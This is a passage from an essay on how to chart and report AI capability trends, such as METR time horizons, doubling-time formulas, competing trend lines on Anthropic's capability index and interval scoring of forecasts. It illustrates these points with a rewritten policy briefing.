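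Writers who convert growth rates into doubling times also need the right formula. Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, in which the doubling time is 72 divided by the percentage growth rate. The rule works for the 9% and 26% growth rates in their problem but not for the much higher rates in AI. For a quantity that grows tenfold in a year, or by 900%, the rule gives a doubling time of about one month, while the exact formula given earlier, ln 2 / ln r, gives 3.6 months.

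Describing effects in terms of time also suits AI policy. Under the illustrative power law used earlier, a legislator could hear either that freezing computing power might delay work-year tasks by about 2.4 years, or that after 1.9 years the freeze would leave the horizon at about 230 hours instead of 2,000. Both statements come from the same formula, but the Swiss results suggest that people would judge the first more accurately.

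### Axes, numbers and drivers

There are arguments for the remaining practices, but no trials have tested them. Each should be judged by whether it prevents one of the four misreadings described earlier: treating growth over time as a property of the technology, reading a straight line on a log-x chart as constant returns, mistaking diminishing returns for a halt, and inferring one quantity's growth from another's.

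**Showing the data on both linear and logarithmic axes can help.** In the earlier experiments, people read values better on a linear axis and recognised growth paths better on a logarithmic one, so a reader with both charts could use the better one for each task. Showing both is most useful when plotting performance against computing power, because the linear chart shows that each equal gain needs ten times as much computing power as the last. It is less useful when plotting against time, because the linear chart gives the false impression of a recent take-off.

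Printing a few values on the logarithmic chart may be an easier fix. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives such values in prose: Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. It then describes what could happen "if this trend holds".

Readers who can see the numbers can check the trend and find two growth rates. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. Extending the faster rate to March 2027 gives about 270 hours, and extending the slower one gives about 96. The apparent slowdown probably comes from the choice of models. GPT-4 had reached about four minutes a year before Claude Opus 3, so some of Anthropic's first-year growth was catching up. Printing the yearly growth rate beside each stretch of the line would have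 shown the difference.

**Naming the input that drives the trend, and forecasting with faster and slower growth in it,** is the most direct way to avoid treating growth as a property of the technology. It also gives readers the two separate forecasts that made the Swiss students more consistent.

The drawback is that people disagree about what drives the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, notes that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year. The post leaned towards coincidence, with other factors temporarily speeding up the growth of time horizons, but suggested that horizons might have become more closely tied to effective compute. If so, slower growth in computing power would soon slow the growth of horizons, but if the match is a coincidence, it is a poor basis for forecasts.

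When people disagree about what drives a trend, a writer can list the possible drivers and say which could stop growing. The LessWrong user dprkay lists several for Anthropic and OpenAI, including the number of researchers, how much AI each researcher uses, and the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning. That share already seems very high, and companies may not be able to double it again.

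### One set of points, several lines

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included a chart of the company's progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also draws on internal benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and says other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

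A few days later, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, published several new versions of the chart, made with Claude Opus 5.5, out of concern that METR's trend lines strongly framed data that could be understood without them. One version had no lines, while others left out some of the models or put the break in a different place. Among Anthropic's models, Sonnet is smaller than Opus, and Mythos is the largest. The table adds two readings by other writers.

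| Version | What the lines suggest |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate, with a break in October 2025 | Progress 1.9 times as fast |
| Other companies' models included | Progress 1.4 times as fast |
| Public models only | A step up at Mythos, then the old pace |
| No Sonnet models, with a jump at Mythos | A jump, then progress 1.63 times as fast |
| The same, with the faster pace starting ten weeks later | A jump, then progress 1.69 times as fast |
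| No Mythos models | About 35 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos models |

The figure of 1.4 comes from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The reading of the public models comes from Mowshowitz, who says it was valid until METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, which rule out a step with no change of pace. dprkay points out that the last row can't hold for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos.

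The choice of trend line strongly affects a forecast. If the recent pace of 29 points a year is 1.9 times the old one, the old pace was about 15. A forecaster who treats the recent gains as a single jump expects the old pace of 15 points next year, while one who treats them as a new slope expects 29. That difference is about the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the same index. Across METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the ratio, the new-slope forecast runs from 17 to 44 points.

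The choice of break point alone can change the result just as much. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the document that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the slope after the break is between 1.86 and 4.28 times the slope before it, depending on which model marks the break. Nostalgebraist's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, described earlier, suggests a different cause from the one METR favours.

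None of this shows that METR's line is wrong, but it does show that a chart with one line hides a decision from readers. dprkay's own conclusion is close to METR's line, with progress now about twice as fast but more like 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

Drawing more than one line on a chart helps readers who would otherwise mistake a bend for a permanent change. In the 2024 stories about AI hitting a "wall", the most useful extra line would have shown the loss that the scaling law predicted for each model's computing power, but no company had published the figures needed to draw it.

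Drawing several lines clutters a chart, and readers may pick the one they already believed in. Schonger and Sele note a related obstacle, that many people think growth must be either linear or exponential. A chart maker can limit these problems by testing the candidates on later data, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves, and drawing only the two or three that predicted best. Publishing the numbers doesn't make the chart harder to read, and it lets others try their own lines. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to take Anthropic's scores from what it calls a "pretty but hard to read plot".

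### Limits and ranges

**It helps to mark where the measurement stops being reliable.** METR did this in May 2026, when it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Shading that part of the chart would make readers less likely to mistake a missing point for a halt in progress, and a label saying what the tasks cover would make them less likely to extend the trend to other work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a good example. It reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, and immediately adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

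The disadvantage is that the unreliable part is usually the newest and most interesting. Readers who ignore it will forecast from older, weaker models, and since early 2025 that would have made their forecasts too low.

Reporting only one success rate can also hide a model's limits. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend line for a 50% success rate, but on or slightly below it for 80%. A writer arguing that AI was accelerating could have shown only the 50% result.

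**Ranges with probabilities.** In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought the true figure could plausibly be above two, though it considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

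The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

News reports left out the uncertainty in METR's estimate. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but METR had said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

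Giving a range corrects false precision and makes a forecast possible to score, but it doesn't prevent any of the four misreadings by itself. A range also takes up space, and a wide one can look evasive. Readers may misjudge the middle of a range that spans a factor of ten, so it needs a central estimate beside it.

### A headline rewritten

In early 2026 the newsletter Natural 20 told readers that the time "it takes for AI agent capability to double" was about four months. Many headlines make the same claim. A briefing for a legislator, with METR's chart beside it, could say this instead:

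> The best AI models complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, according to the evaluator METR. This task length was one hour in early 2025 and has since doubled about every four months, as companies spent more on computing and improved their methods. At the same pace, it would reach 320 hours, or two months' work, by December 2027, with an 80% chance of being between 100 and 1,000 hours by then. If computing power stopped growing, reaching 320 hours might take until early 2029. On the chart's logarithmic vertical scale, each gridline is ten times the one below. METR has timed people on few of the longest tasks, and models do worse than people on work that needs judgment.

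The opening sentence replaces "capability" with the length of software tasks that models complete at a 50% success rate. A legislator who reads no further will still know that the tasks are software and that the models fail half the time at that length.

The two dated values let readers check the doubling time. Going from one hour to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings, and 21 months divided by 5.3 is about four months. "Has doubled" describes the past, and the forecast is in a separate sentence.

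The briefing's sentence on the driver covers two inputs and what might happen without one of them. It gives the effect as a delay, from December 2027 to early 2029, because people judged time gained better than quantities avoided. The later date comes from the illustrative power law, in which the doubling time lengthens from four months to nine, so three doublings take 27 months. The sentence uses "might" because the calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace.

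The probabilities are invented for this example, but the ends of the range follow from assumed doubling times. A nine-month doubling time would give a horizon of 100 hours, and reaching 1,000 hours would require a doubling about every 2.6 months, faster than METR has yet reported.

The gridline sentence warns against reading a logarithmic scale as linear, which was the most common mistake in the Vilnius experiment. The closing sentence covers the weak point in the measurement and the kind of work it leaves out.

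The new version is much longer than the headline but still leaves things out. It gives no figure for an 80% success rate, and it treats a doubling time of four months as settled, although *METR Time Horizons* estimated three months for 2025 alone and four for 2024 and 2025 together. A longer briefing should include the 80% figure and both doubling times.

### Scoring the statement later

The original claim is almost impossible to score, since it has no unit and no end date. Natural 20 also forecast that by mid-2026 AI agents could be handling tasks that take people weeks. METR's update in November put the best models at about one work week, so the forecast was too high on that measure. But "could" lets the writer say that it was only a possibility. Anthropic's forecast that tasks of several days could come into range in 2026 is hedged in the same way, although it came true at a 50% success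 rate.

A forecaster first sets the rules for scoring the briefing. The rules could use METR's central estimate for the best publicly available model on December 31, 2027. They should also cover what happens if METR changes its tasks or, as with several strong models in spring 2026, publishes no figure.

Statisticians often score ranges with the interval score, in which lower is better. For an 80% range it is

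score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

The 10 is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss. For time horizons, the forecaster should take logarithms first, so that a result twice the upper limit adds the same penalty at any scale. The table compares the briefing's range with a narrower one that another forecaster might have given.

| Horizon in December 2027 | Score for 100 to 1,000 hours | Score for 250 to 400 hours |
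|---|---|---|
| 320 hours | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 600 hours | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 hours | 4.0 | 7.2 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one if it contains the outcome and much worse if it doesn't, so a forecaster gains nothing by overstating or understating their uncertainty.

One result can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Ten separate 80% ranges from a calibrated forecaster should contain about eight of the results, and would contain five or fewer only about 3% of the time. But if all ten are about AI benchmarks, they will tend to miss together, as they did in the 2022 tournament, so the ten should cover different subjects.

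If computing power keeps growing, nobody can score the forecast's claim about what would happen if it stopped. The forecaster can still record how fast computing power grew and use that to find the source of an error. Suppose the horizon in December 2027 turns out to be 150 hours, less than half the central forecast. If computing power grew fourfold, the power law behind the forecast was wrong. If it grew only 1.5-fold, the same law would have predicted about 140 hours, so the mistake was in the forecast of spending.
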